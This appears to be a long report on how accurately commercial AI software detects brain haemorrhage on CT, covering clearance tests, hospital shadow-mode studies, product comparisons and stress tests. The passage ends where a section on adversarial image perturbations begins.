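The FDA cleared Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke (K232496) in November 2023. The FDA file describes a test on 267 scans, of which 40 showed haemorrhage, 112 a large vessel occlusion and 115 neither. Brainomix excluded three others as technically inadequate. The software flagged 37 of the 40 haemorrhages, a sensitivity of 92.5% (95% interval 80.97% to 98.36%). With so few haemorrhages in the test, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to 19%.

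The lower end of that interval can fall above or below 80%, depending on the formula. The intervals in Brainomix's July 2023 file match the Clopper–Pearson method, a cautious standard formula, which gives a lower end of 79.6% for 37 out of 40. The November file gives no numerical goal, but the product would have narrowly failed under the July goal and formula.

Specificity was 87.22%, with false alarms on 29 of the 227 scans without haemorrhage, or about one in eight. In the July test, the same algorithm had raised false alarms on 15 of 174 such scans, or about one in twelve. Nearly half of the 227 scans came from patients with a large vessel occlusion, in whom a fresh clot can appear bright. This may explain the difference, although Brainomix published no breakdown. The higher rate is probably the better guide for a stroke team, which would have to dismiss each false alarm before giving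 the drug.

Brainomix estimated the time to notification by adding up the times for sending the images, analysing them and delivering the alert. The total was 62 seconds using the shortest time for each step and 134 seconds using the longest, against a limit of 3.5 minutes. If the 70-year-old woman's scan finished at 21:33, an alert would arrive before 21:36, early enough to influence the decision.

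### Three clearances from 2025

More recent tests have included more haemorrhages. The table adds JLK-ICH, Methinks NCCT Stroke (whose file Innolitics also reproduces) and the product in Innolitics' *Scaida BrainCT-ICH (v1.0)*. The numbers of missed bleeds are calculated from the published percentages.

| Product and date of US clearance | Haemorrhages in test | Missed | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
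|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, November 2023 | 40 | 3 | 92.5% (81.0–98.4) | 87.2% |
| JLK-ICH, January 2025 | 188 | 5 | 97.3% (94.8–99.5) | 97.9% |
| Methinks NCCT Stroke, June 2025 | 132 | 7 | 94.7% (89.3–97.8) | 99.5% |
| Scaida BrainCT-ICH, November 2025 | 188 | 25 | 86.7% (81.1–90.8) | 88.7% |

Scaida passed narrowly. With two more misses, the lower end of its interval would have fallen below 80%.

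Each company chose its own scans, so the table does not show which product is best. In the JLK-ICH test, 107 of the 188 haemorrhages measured at least 10 ml, about two teaspoons, and bleeds of that size are comparatively easy to see. mlHealth 360, the company behind Scaida, used nearly equal numbers of four types of haemorrhage, including subdural and subarachnoid bleeds, which are often faint.

The mix of bleed types in a test set can change the measured sensitivity considerably. In its July 2023 test, Brainomix's software found 57 of 59 bleeds confined to the brain tissue and all 7 confined to the brain's fluid-filled chambers, but only 12 of 18 subdural and 5 of 14 subarachnoid bleeds. Most of the rest were mixed bleeds, and it missed one of those 69. Overall sensitivity was 89%. If the set had contained equal numbers of the four single types, and the detection rate for each had stayed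 the same, sensitivity would have been about 75%.

### How many haemorrhages a claim needs

A simple calculation shows how strong a claim each test can support. Suppose the software misses a share *p* of haemorrhages, and a test contains *n* of them. The chance that it catches every one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a perfect score, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

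(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

If the software had missed none of the 40 haemorrhages in the Brainomix test, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been 3/40, or 7.5%, so the test could not have excluded a miss rate of one in 14. The software missed three, and the same kind of bound is then about 18%.

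A claim that the software misses fewer than 1% of haemorrhages needs about 300 of them and no miss. The 1% is only an illustration, but a doctor relying on an unflagged scan would want a figure of roughly that order. If the software misses any, the test has to be larger:

| Haemorrhages missed in the test | Haemorrhages needed to show a miss rate under 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 |
| 1 | About 475 |
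| 2 | About 630 |
| 3 | About 775 |

A company would be wise to plan for one of the larger tests, because a test of 300 haemorrhages can easily fail good software. Software with a true miss rate of one in 300 comfortably meets the claim, but it has a 63% chance of missing at least one haemorrhage in that test, which is enough to fail.

None of the tests in the earlier table could have supported the 1% claim, because even a perfect score on 188 haemorrhages gives a bound of 1.6%. CuraCloud tested CuraRad-ICH on more haemorrhages (213), but Innolitics gives a sensitivity of 90.6%, which implies 20 misses.

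Larger tests are feasible. According to Innolitics, Harrison.ai used 2,027 CT scans from five US hospital networks to test software for flagging recent ischaemic strokes before its clearance in March 2026. Scans showing haemorrhages are scarcer than head scans in general, but several companies have already collected nearly 200. The 80% goal gives them little reason to collect more.

### Scans and patients the tests leave out

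The calculation assumes that the test scans resemble those the hospital will send to the software. Small bleeds are the clearest problem. Brainomix's July 2023 results by volume imply that the software found 103 of 104 haemorrhages of at least 5 ml, but only 18 of 32 below 1 ml, including 9 of 19 below 0.4 ml (roughly eight drops). Rapid NCCT Stroke, which Brainomix used as the comparison for its November version, is labelled as reliably detecting only bleeds of 0.4 ml or more.

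Other companies' tests included too few small bleeds to show how reliably their tools detect them. JLK-ICH missed five bleeds in total, four of them among the 20 below 1 ml. Methinks missed two of only ten small bleeds, so its sensitivity for them could be anywhere from 44% to 97.5%. A tool can therefore score well overall but perform poorly on small bleeds, which a tired reader is also most likely to overlook.

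Manufacturers also exclude some patients. Aidoc's 2022 haemorrhage test left out scans with movement or severe streaks from metal, although confused stroke patients often move. Its 2026 aneurysm test excluded only scans that did not cover enough of the head, so a stricter test is possible.

Results from one hospital or scanner may not apply to another. In the July 2023 test, 237 of the 341 scans came from a single hospital in Boston. CuraCloud drew a similar number of scans from 296 imaging facilities, so its result depends less on local equipment and practice.

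Brainomix has since replaced its haemorrhage algorithm, and the FDA cleared the new version in August 2025. According to the file on Innolitics, it found 96.4% of 167 haemorrhages. The label covers Siemens scanners, but only seven of the haemorrhages came from them. The software missed one of the seven, so the confidence interval for its sensitivity on Siemens scanners runs from 49% to 99%.

The update also removed the label's exclusion of isolated subarachnoid haemorrhage. Sensitivity for subarachnoid bleeding had risen from 35.7% to 85.7%, but the new confidence interval runs from 61% to 98%, so the software could still be missing more than a third of these bleeds.

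The numbers of haemorrhages by age, sex and slice thickness match those in the 2023 test exactly, so Brainomix apparently used the same scans again. This makes the two versions easy to compare. But developers who know where the first version failed can favour changes that suit those scans, even without training the software on them. A fresh set of scans would give a more reliable estimate of accuracy.

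These tests also did not examine how clinicians use the software. Brainomix and Methinks both compared their products with radiologists, but only for large vessel occlusion, and the radiologists worked without the software. The results cannot show whether a doctor would catch the haemorrhages that the software misses, or would look less carefully when it gives no alert.

The timing results have a similar limit. Innolitics reports that in Infervision's test of InferRead CT Stroke.AI, cleared in August 2021, the software flagged a scan after 1.07 minutes on average, while radiologists took 75.4 minutes to open one. Because these times measure different events, they show that an alert could arrive early, but not that it would save time. A patient gains time only if someone then opens the scan sooner, and a stroke team that reads the images at the scanner does not have a 75-minute wait in the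 first place.

### When a modest test is enough

A test of this size is defensible for software that only reorders a queue. The FDA reviewed the first triage product through a route for new devices of low to moderate risk. Because radiologists still read the scans that such software fails to flag, a more precise miss rate would change little for patients, while requiring several hundred more haemorrhage cases would raise costs and delay a useful product.

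This argument fails if clinicians give thrombolysis because the tool did not flag a scan. At the miss rate in the 40-case test, about 8 of every 100 patients with haemorrhage could then receive the drug, or as many as 19 at the upper end of the interval.

When the software is used as a second reader, the important figure is how often it and the clinician miss the same bleed. A standalone test does not measure this.

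A company seeking clearance for rule-out use would need a different test, with several hundred haemorrhages from patients with suspected stroke. The test would have to include enough small, subdural and subarachnoid bleeds to report results for each separately, and it could not exclude scans because the patient moved. The company would probably also lower the alert threshold and accept more false alarms.

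## Independent accuracy tests on consecutive hospital scans

Manufacturers choose the scans for a clearance test. A hospital can instead take every head CT it performs over a few months, in order, and compare the software's output with the radiologists' findings. A consecutive series contains small bleeds, old bleeds and calcium deposits in the proportions staff see in practice. Researchers in several countries have run such tests, and some found the software much less accurate than the clearance files suggest.

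### Testing software in shadow mode

In shadow mode, software analyses live scans while the hospital hides the results from clinicians. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aidoc's haemorrhage software in this mode at Geneva University Hospitals. For three months, the emergency department's scanners sent head CTs to the software as well as to the radiologists. The software's results went to a restricted part of the image archive, and a computing analyst outside the study held them for six months before releasing them to the lead researcher.

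Because clinicians don't see the software's output, its errors can't harm patients. Their readings are also independent, so researchers can record which bleeds the clinicians and the software each missed. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) adds that shadow mode can reveal slow processing, incompatible files and other technical faults on incoming cases. Shadow mode cannot show whether clinicians would work faster or decide differently if they saw the output.

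The method has no agreed rules. *The silent trial* (2022) was an early paper describing it as a bridge between development and clinical use, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) still reports inconsistent terms and no formal guidance. Anyone relying on such a study therefore has to check who could see the tool's output, which scans the researchers left out and how they decided whether a bleed was present.

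### What the software missed in Geneva

In Geneva, residents (radiologists in training) read emergency scans first, day and night. A qualified radiologist later checked each report, and the final version was the reference standard. Of 2,153 scans, 331 showed haemorrhage. The software flagged 84.0% of these, and the residents reported 96.4%. The software also raised 101 false alarms, while the residents raised about 8.

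| Type of haemorrhage | Scans | Missed by software | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdural | 65 | 27 | 58.5% | 95.4% |
| Subarachnoid | 70 | 15 | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Within brain tissue | 58 | 7 | 87.9% | 96.6% |
| Epidural | 8 | 1 | 87.5% | 100% |
| More than one type | 130 | 3 | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| All | 331 | 53 | 84.0% | 96.4% |

The bottom row combines simple and complicated cases, and the software did much better on the complicated ones. When a scan shows several types of bleeding, the software needs to find only one of them to raise a correct alert. Among the 201 scans with a single type, the software detected the bleeding in about three in four, while the residents detected it in 95%. Similarly, the software flagged 95.2% of scans with blood in several places but only 69.2% of those with blood in one place.

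Most of the missed bleeds were small. Nineteen of the 27 subdural bleeds were fresh but only 2 to 5 mm thick, and lay mainly along the folds of membrane that divide the brain. The other eight were older and therefore darker on CT. All seven missed bleeds within brain tissue measured 2 to 5 mm. The residents' 12 misses were also mostly faint, including seven small subarachnoid bleeds, although one was a 12 mm bleed in brain tissue.

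In the clearance test for its 2022 version, Aidoc's software missed 4 of 104 haemorrhages, or about 4%, compared with 16% in Geneva. The Geneva team used version 1.0, so part of the gap may be due to later improvements. The company's test also excluded some difficult scans, and the bleeds in the remaining scans may have been larger than those in Geneva. Only a test of the newer version on a similar consecutive series could separate the effect of the software changes from that of the differences in scans.

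### Patients scanned for suspected ischaemic stroke

The Geneva study's overall figures include many patients with head injuries. The relevant group for thrombolysis is the 761 scans that doctors ordered for suspected ischaemia, of which 8.9% showed haemorrhage. The published percentages imply 68 bleeds, of which the software missed 4 and the residents missed 2. The software's sensitivity was higher in this group (94.1%) than when doctors already suspected bleeding (80.6%). Pedrini and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suggest that the suspected-bleeding group may have included more old bleeds.

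*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow-mode test of BrainScan on patients with suspected ischaemic stroke in Plovdiv, Bulgaria. The software flagged 116 of 120 haemorrhages and raised two false alarms.

| | Geneva, Aidoc | Geneva, residents | Plovdiv, BrainScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 761 | 761 | 1,419 |
| Haemorrhages | 68 | 68 | 120 |
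| Missed | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Missed per 1,000 scans | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| False alarms per 1,000 scans | 49 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A doctor in Geneva who relied on the absence of an alert would have missed bleeds in 4 of 660 unflagged patients, or about 6 per 1,000 (95% interval roughly 2 to 15). The software missed 5.9% of haemorrhages (1.6% to 14.4%) and the residents missed 2.9% (0.4% to 10.2%), but the group is too small to show which was better at finding them. The difference in false alarms is clearer, as the software wrongly flagged 37 patients whom the residents correctly cleared. Each false alarm could delay the drug or lead a doctor to withhold it.

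Not all 761 patients were candidates for thrombolysis. Some will have arrived too late, recovered before the scan or had symptoms too mild to treat. If one in five had qualified, a figure invented for illustration, and the missed bleeds had been spread evenly, about one in every 1,000 scans would have been of a candidate whose bleed the software missed. The even spread is doubtful, because a bleed that causes a disabling deficit is probably larger, and the software is more likely to flag it. However, a candidate with a blocked artery might also have a thin subdural bleed from a fall, which the software often misses.

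The case for rule-out use is somewhat stronger with these figures than with the invented example in the first section. Among 1,000 treated patients, replacing the resident's reading with the software's would expose about three more bleeding patients to the drug. Going by the registry association described earlier, saving 15 minutes might help about ten more walk out of hospital. But a death from bleeding is worse than a lost chance of walking unaided, and the interval extends to 15 bleeding patients per 1,000. Geneva also had a resident on duty around the clock, so relying on the software there would have saved little time.

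The Plovdiv results look better still, but the researchers excluded poor-quality scans and patients with epilepsy, brain tumours or neurodegenerative disease. Stroke teams treat people with dementia or epilepsy every week. The series also included repeat scans, some from intensive care. In scans taken after stroke treatment, leaked dye can also look like blood.

### Three products on the same scans

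To compare products fairly, researchers have to run them on the same patients. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three products on 3,902 consecutive emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital. They sent stored scans to three companies whose products already had both a European CE mark and US clearance. Aidoc agreed to be named, while the other two asked for anonymity.

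Haemorrhage was present on 176 scans (4.5%). The on-call radiologist, usually a resident, read each scan first, and a fully qualified radiologist read it again within a few days.

| | Haemorrhages missed | Sensitivity | False alarms | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 68 | 61.4% | 105 | 98.2% |
| Product B | 64 | 63.6% | 94 | 98.3% |
| Aidoc | 17 | 90.3% | 39 | 99.5% |
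| First reader | 24 | 86.4% | 21 | 99.4% |
| Second reader | 8 | 95.5% | 17 | 99.8% |

Products A and B missed more than a third of the haemorrhages. Even the upper ends of their confidence intervals for sensitivity, 68.6% and 70.7%, are well below the 80% minimum that several manufacturers set in their clearance tests. Their negative predictive values still look reassuring because so few patients had a haemorrhage.

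Aidoc's software had higher sensitivity and also raised fewer false alarms, so a lower alert threshold cannot explain the higher sensitivity. The other products made different kinds of error. Of product A's 110 false marks, 85 were on the falx (the membrane between the two halves of the brain) or nearby veins. Product B more often marked normal brain tissue, or places where the reviewers could find nothing to explain the alert.

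Two companies stayed anonymous, so a hospital cannot use the study to avoid the weaker products. NICE's list, which restricts Aidoc to research, does not help either, because it reflects evidence about treatment rather than which product finds the most haemorrhages.

A hospital also cannot assume that the best product in Stockholm will do as well elsewhere. Pedrini and colleagues list five earlier studies of Aidoc's software, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 92.3%. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the best and worst products in Stockholm. The studies differed in software version, patients and reference standard, so the range does not measure the effect of location alone. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread in sensitivity across 13 products, from 68.2% to 99.7%. It identified 19 products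 on the market, six of which had no published study.

Products also differ in which types of bleed they tend to miss. In *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2024), Viz.ai's software detected 85% of haemorrhages in 4,203 consecutive scans. It detected 83% of subdural bleeds, the type Aidoc's software handled worst in Geneva, but only 44% of bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled chambers.

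The false alarm rate can change more than sensitivity between a clearance test and ordinary use. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, tested RAPID ICH on 844 consecutive emergency scans from a Danish hospital. The software found 55 of 63 haemorrhages, a sensitivity of 87.3%, which is close to the 89.9% in the clearance file for the same version. But its specificity was 74%, compared with 94.3% in the file. It raised 203 false alarms, so nearly four in five of its alerts were wrong. Thickened membranes and calcium deposits accounted for most of the false alarms.

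Antulov and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of earlier studies partly because fewer of their patients had a haemorrhage. This cannot by itself change specificity, which depends only on scans without haemorrhage. More likely, those scans contained more features that resemble blood, such as calcium deposits, which become more common with age. The patients' median age was 67, and stroke patients are often older still. A similar false alarm rate among stroke patients would interrupt treatment for about one in four of those without haemorrhage.

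A first-year resident read the same Danish scans without seeing the software's output and did better on both measures, with a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 90.8%. However, this was only one resident, who read the scans during normal working hours with no patient waiting. The software tested was version 1.0, which was current in 2021. The clearance file for version 3.0 reports 96.8% sensitivity and 100% specificity, but version 1.0's results give a hospital reason to check the specificity on its own scans.

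Clinicians might also show a scan to a general-purpose AI model that accepts images. *Where Are We Now?* (2026) tested three such models on head CT and found accuracies of 59% to 62%, compared with 68.5% for a medical student. The figures imply equal numbers of cases with and without haemorrhage, so guessing would have scored 50%. In *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (2025), the best of five models correctly diagnosed 35% of a broader set of cases, compared with 86.2% for neuroradiologists. Both studies used models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, that newer ones have long since replaced, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

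### Whether human and machine errors cancel out

Supporters of AI as a second reader often argue that people and machines make different mistakes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) makes the general argument that even if the software finds more bleeds than the doctor, it may miss some that the doctor finds, so the two together can outperform either alone.

If the software's errors were unrelated to the clinician's, it would detect the bleeds that the clinician missed as often as any others. The expected number of these detections would then be the number of bleeds the clinician missed multiplied by the software's sensitivity.

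| Study | Missed by human readers | Caught by software | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, residents | 12 | 6 | 10.1 |
| Stockholm, first reader and Aidoc | 24 | 17 | 21.7 |
| Stockholm, first reader and product B | 24 | 3 | 15.3 |

In all three comparisons, the software caught fewer bleeds than expected if errors were unrelated. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with unrelated errors, fewer than one study in 100 would produce as many shared misses as the six in Geneva. The same is true of the seven misses that Aidoc's software shared with the first reader in Stockholm. Aidoc's software missed 7% of the bleeds that the first reader found, but 29% of those that the first reader overlooked.

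An obvious reason is that some bleeds are hard to see on the scan. In Stockholm, the bleeds that human readers missed were mainly very small subdural ones over the top of the brain, and the software also has difficulty with small subdural bleeds. Training may add to the problem, because developers trained all three products on scans labelled by radiologists, and a radiologist who overlooks a faint bleed labels the scan as normal.

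Software can still be useful as a second reader. Residents in Geneva missed 3.6% of haemorrhages, and the software would have halved that to 1.8% if they had acted on every correct alert. Multiplying the residents' miss rate by the software's, which assumes that their errors are independent, gives about 0.6%. A hospital that uses this calculation in its safety argument could therefore underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of three.

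Using software to find these extra bleeds also produces false alarms. In Geneva, the software raised about 17 for each bleed it would have added to the residents' findings. In Stockholm, Aidoc's software raised about two for each added bleed, partly because the first readers there missed more bleeds, leaving more for the software to find.

Two other studies offer at best weak evidence that errors cancel out. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) tested qER on 682 scans at a French trauma centre and found a sensitivity of 88.8%. Residents on night shifts, working without the software's output, missed three bleeds, and the software caught two of them. If its errors were unrelated to the residents', it would catch 2.7 of the three on average, but three cases are too few to show whether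 the errors are related.

The larger study, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 Moscow hospitals and three products. Among 1,101 haemorrhages, radiologists missed 12 and the software missed 45, with none in common. The researchers call this complete complementarity, but zero shared misses would be the most likely result even if the errors were unrelated, since the expected number would be only 12 × 45 / 1,101, or about 0.5.

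In the Moscow study, which was also not in shadow mode, radiologists could see the software's output while writing their reports, so their misses were not independent of it. The experts who supplied the reference standard could see both the reports and the output. A bleed that appeared in neither would have been the hardest for them to notice, which would have kept the count of shared misses low.

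### Bleeds that nobody reported

Shared misses are hard to count because a study can count a bleed only if someone or something detects it. Järlevi and colleagues re-examined the 385 scans that a radiologist or at least one of the products had flagged. They counted the other 3,517 as free of haemorrhage without looking at them again. A faint bleed that both radiologists and all three products missed would therefore count as a true negative.

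This affects the comparison between radiologists and software. Both radiologists missed the same eight haemorrhages, which were counted only because a product flagged them. Aidoc's software found six of the eight, but that proportion is bound to look high because the products' flags helped determine which cases were included. A fairer test uses the 16 haemorrhages that the first reader missed and the second found. Aidoc's software caught 11 of these (69%), well below its overall sensitivity of 90.3%.

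If one in 500 of the unexamined scans contained a hidden bleed, the total would rise by seven. The number of bleeds missed by both Aidoc's software and the first reader would double from 7 to 14, and their combined sensitivity would fall from 96.0% to 92.3%. The true number of hidden bleeds could be zero, and Järlevi and colleagues consider the risk that they missed a clinically significant bleed minimal. If they had re-read a random 1,500 of the unflagged scans and found no blood, they would have shown, by the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, that the rate was below one in 500.

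The Geneva reference standard has a different weakness, because the qualified radiologist checked the resident's report instead of reading the scan independently. People who have just read "no haemorrhage" may be less likely to find one, which would overstate the residents' accuracy. A senior radiologist reviewed the images that the software had marked and found no bleed missing from the final reports, so the standard did not count any of the software's correct alerts as false. Nobody re-read the more than 1,700 scans that the resident, the qualified radiologist and the software had all classed as negative.

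The Danish and French teams had experts review every scan without seeing the software's output. This is slower but can reveal shared misses. A later scan or an MRI can settle some cases that experts cannot judge from the plain CT, but hospitals will not have one for every patient.

Järlevi's combined figures also assume that the first reader accepts every correct alert from Aidoc's software and dismisses every false one. Under this assumption, adding the software raised the reader's sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0% with no loss of specificity. Järlevi and colleagues call this result an idealised upper limit. If the reader had accepted a quarter of the 39 false alarms, the number of patients wrongly diagnosed with haemorrhage would have risen from 21 to about 31.

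Readers do not always accept correct alerts either. The software had flagged all 12 bleeds that the Moscow radiologists left out of their reports, and the radiologists had access to its output. One of the 12 was an old subdural bleed in a 67-year-old man scanned for suspected stroke.

### How much a hospital can learn from its own scans

Because results vary so much between sites, Järlevi and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a product locally before using it. Hospitals can do this in shadow mode, which *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) suggests using to estimate how many alerts staff will receive. An excessive false alarm rate would show up quickly. At the rate in the Danish study, 100 scans without haemorrhage would produce about 26 false alarms, compared with 6 at the rate in the clearance file.

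A local test can also show how often the software returns no result. The French team excluded 67 of about 750 adult trauma scans (9%) because the archive contained no report from the software. The Stockholm study could not have measured this, because the researchers sent stored scans to the companies and did not connect the software to the hospital's network.

Some hospitals already use such results in their safety work. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), a British health service team ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode, then used the findings to choose its settings and prepare the hospital's safety case.

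Measuring the miss rate takes much longer. At the rate haemorrhages appeared in Geneva's suspected-ischaemia group, a hospital would need about 13 months to collect 300, the minimum for showing a miss rate below 1%. A smaller hospital that scans 500 such patients a year would need almost seven years, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software by then. Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results, provided they use the same software version and check their scans the same way. Even then, they would have few examples of rare types of bleed. The three months of Danish scans included only two haemorrhages confined to the brain's fluid-filled chambers.

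## Stress tests with difficult, altered and tampered scans

A hospital's own scans contain too few of the rarest and hardest cases to show how the software handles them. A stress test therefore uses such cases gathered on purpose, or ordinary scans altered to make them difficult.

A scan can be difficult because it contains natural features that hide or resemble blood, because it comes from equipment or settings unlike those the developers used, or because an intruder has changed it. A manufacturer can help with the first problem by training its software on more scans with calcium deposits, and a hospital can help with the second by retesting the software after replacing a scanner, but neither step stops someone from editing an image.

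### Dye that looks like blood

Stroke patients often receive an injection of iodine dye so that their arteries show up on a scan. The dye can leak into damaged brain tissue and look like fresh blood on a plain CT taken a day later. Dual-energy CT, which scans with two X-ray energies, can distinguish iodine from blood.

In *Assessment of commercially available artificial intelligence software for differentiating hemorrhage from contrast*, Olsen and Ginat (2025) used dual-energy CT to check Aidoc's software on 45 scans from 23 patients in Chicago. The scans were taken one to two days after treatment with tenecteplase, and each had a bright area that was blood, dye or both. The software flagged 15 of the 29 scans with haemorrhage (sensitivity 51.7%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 16 without (specificity 50.0%), so it did no better than chance. Many of its false alarms were on especially bright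 dye, and it missed all three haemorrhages that consisted of tiny specks.

A larger study in Salzburg produced much better results with software from the same company. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (Endler, Ouaret and colleagues, 2026) examined 495 plain CTs taken within 48 hours of clot removal. The software flagged 189 of 197 haemorrhages (sensitivity 95.9%) and raised 46 false alarms on the other 298 scans (specificity 84.6%). Routine radiology reports had lower sensitivity (91.9%) but higher specificity (96.3%).

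The choice of scans could explain the whole difference in specificity. The Chicago team left out 53 scans with no bright area. If the software had correctly left all 53 unflagged, its specificity would have been 61 out of 69 (88%), slightly higher than in Salzburg. A test set with many easy scans can therefore produce a high specificity even if the software fails on every hard one.

The difference in sensitivity is harder to explain, because adding scans without blood does not affect sensitivity. The Chicago study had only 29 scans with haemorrhage, some from the same patient, and its confidence interval was 32.5% to 70.6%. The reference standards also differed. The Salzburg experts could see the software's output when they judged the plain CTs, so they may have accepted some leaked dye as blood when the software flagged it. They attributed 19 of the 46 false alarms to blood vessels and 12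 to healthy brain next to darker, damaged tissue, but did not list leaked dye as a cause.

Doctors use these later scans to decide when to start drugs that prevent new clots. Before thrombolysis, the plain CT normally comes first, so few patients have dye in the brain. Exceptions include patients transferred from a hospital that has already scanned their arteries and patients who have a second stroke within days.

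### Metal, movement, surgery and calcium

Dental fillings and implants cause bright and dark streaks on CT, and brain surgery leaves blood, air and altered anatomy. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, tested VeriScout on 527 consecutive scans in Sydney. Its developers had excluded scans with severe streaks or past surgery from the training set, but the researchers found no loss of accuracy on these scans. In 45 scans taken after brain surgery, the software found all 20 haemorrhages and raised one false alarm.

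This result is reassuring about mild streaks but not severe ones. Of the 111 scans with metal streaks, only 18 had severe streaks, and the published figures imply that one of those 18 showed a haemorrhage. The software detected that haemorrhage but wrongly flagged two of the other 17 scans.

The evidence on surgery is mixed. The review *Deep learning in neurosurgery* describes a 3,605-scan test of Aidoc's software in which previous brain surgery reduced accuracy. *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* reports two false alarms after operations, one in a 69-year-old man who had had a pituitary tumour removed.

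There is little evidence on how movement affects AI tools that read head CT. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* found no relevant difference on scans with artefacts or poor positioning, but its 435 scans included only about 50 haemorrhages in total. The clearest measured drop comes from an MRI study, *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, in which movement cut an AI tool's accuracy for haemorrhage from 88% to 67% and human readers' accuracy from 100% to 93%. Movement affects MRI and CT differently, so these figures cannot be applied to CT, but they show that software can fail on images that people can still read.

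Calcium deposits are a common cause of false alarms. In the French trauma study, Mabit and colleagues attributed 16 of 46 false alarms to calcium, nine to streaks from dense bone and seven to tumours. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* shows typical false alarms on calcified spots in the falx and the tentorium, the folds of membrane that divide the brain. Thin subdural bleeds lie along the same folds, and the software tested in Geneva often missed them. A useful test set therefore needs both calcified spots and thin bleeds along these folds, to check that the software can tell them apart.

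### When the scanner or the software changes

A CT scanner builds each image from X-ray views taken at many angles. Taking fewer views is an experimental way to reduce the radiation dose. In *Improving Automated Hemorrhage Detection in Sparse-view CT via U-Net-based Artifact Reduction* (2023), Thalhammer, Schultheiß and colleagues measured how this affects automated haemorrhage detection. They trained a detector on ordinary scans from 17,545 patients. Then they rebuilt the scans of 1,000 other patients from fewer and fewer simulated views, which added streaks to the images.

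| Views used | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| 1,024 | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| 512 | 86.2% | 80.8% |
| 256 | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| 256, streaks reduced by a second network | 88.9% | 92.6% |

Every row uses the same patients, so image quality alone explains the decline. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and refer to single image slices rather than whole scans. The researchers chose a new alert threshold for each row to best balance the errors. A hospital product normally keeps its threshold fixed, so either its sensitivity or its specificity could fall further.

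Most tests on unfamiliar scanners are less controlled. *Development and External Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* describes a test of a model for detecting subarachnoid haemorrhage at five smaller hospitals, whose scanners were newer than those used for the training scans. The model found all eight of these haemorrhages in 519 scans, with a specificity of 87%. This is encouraging, but a model that misses up to 31% of these bleeds could plausibly find all eight.

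Slice thickness matters because a thick slice blends a small bleed with the brain above and below it. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* tested a model on a collection with thinner slices than its training scans. But the collection also came from different hospitals, so the test could not isolate the effect of thickness. Hospitals can isolate it by comparing a model's results on thick and thin versions of the same scan, which a scanner can produce from one pass. The Salzburg scanner routinely produced 1 mm and 4 mm versions of each scan.

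Some newer scanners use neural networks to turn the X-ray measurements into less noisy images. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a head CT study in which radiologists rated such images more highly. The study did not measure whether bleeds remained detectable. This is of some concern because the second network in Thalhammer's experiment blurred sharp details as the number of views fell, and such blurring could hide a small subarachnoid bleed.

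Updating a scanner's software can also raise or lower an AI tool's accuracy. In a breast ultrasound study, *The impact of updated imaging software*, two models performed better on images from the updated version and one performed worse. Five radiology societies suggest in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that hospitals record the characteristics of their scans when they adopt a tool, then re-evaluate the tool if those characteristics change.

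Updates to the haemorrhage software need testing too. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) ran two Siemens prototypes on the same 996 head CTs in Würzburg. The newer one found 91 of 103 haemorrhages (88.3% sensitivity), compared with 80 (77.7%) for the older one, but false alarms doubled from 22 to 44, lowering specificity from 97.5% to 95.1%.

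The newer prototype also analysed another 1,964 scans from the same hospital and scanner model. The totals imply that it found 203 of the 211 haemorrhages in this second group, or 96.2%. If the hospital had tested the old version on the first group and the new version on the second, sensitivity would have appeared to rise by 18.5 percentage points, but nearly eight of those points would have come from the choice of scans.

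### Invisible changes that fool software

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too slight for people to notice, that an attacker calculates to make software give the wrong answer. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the software's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

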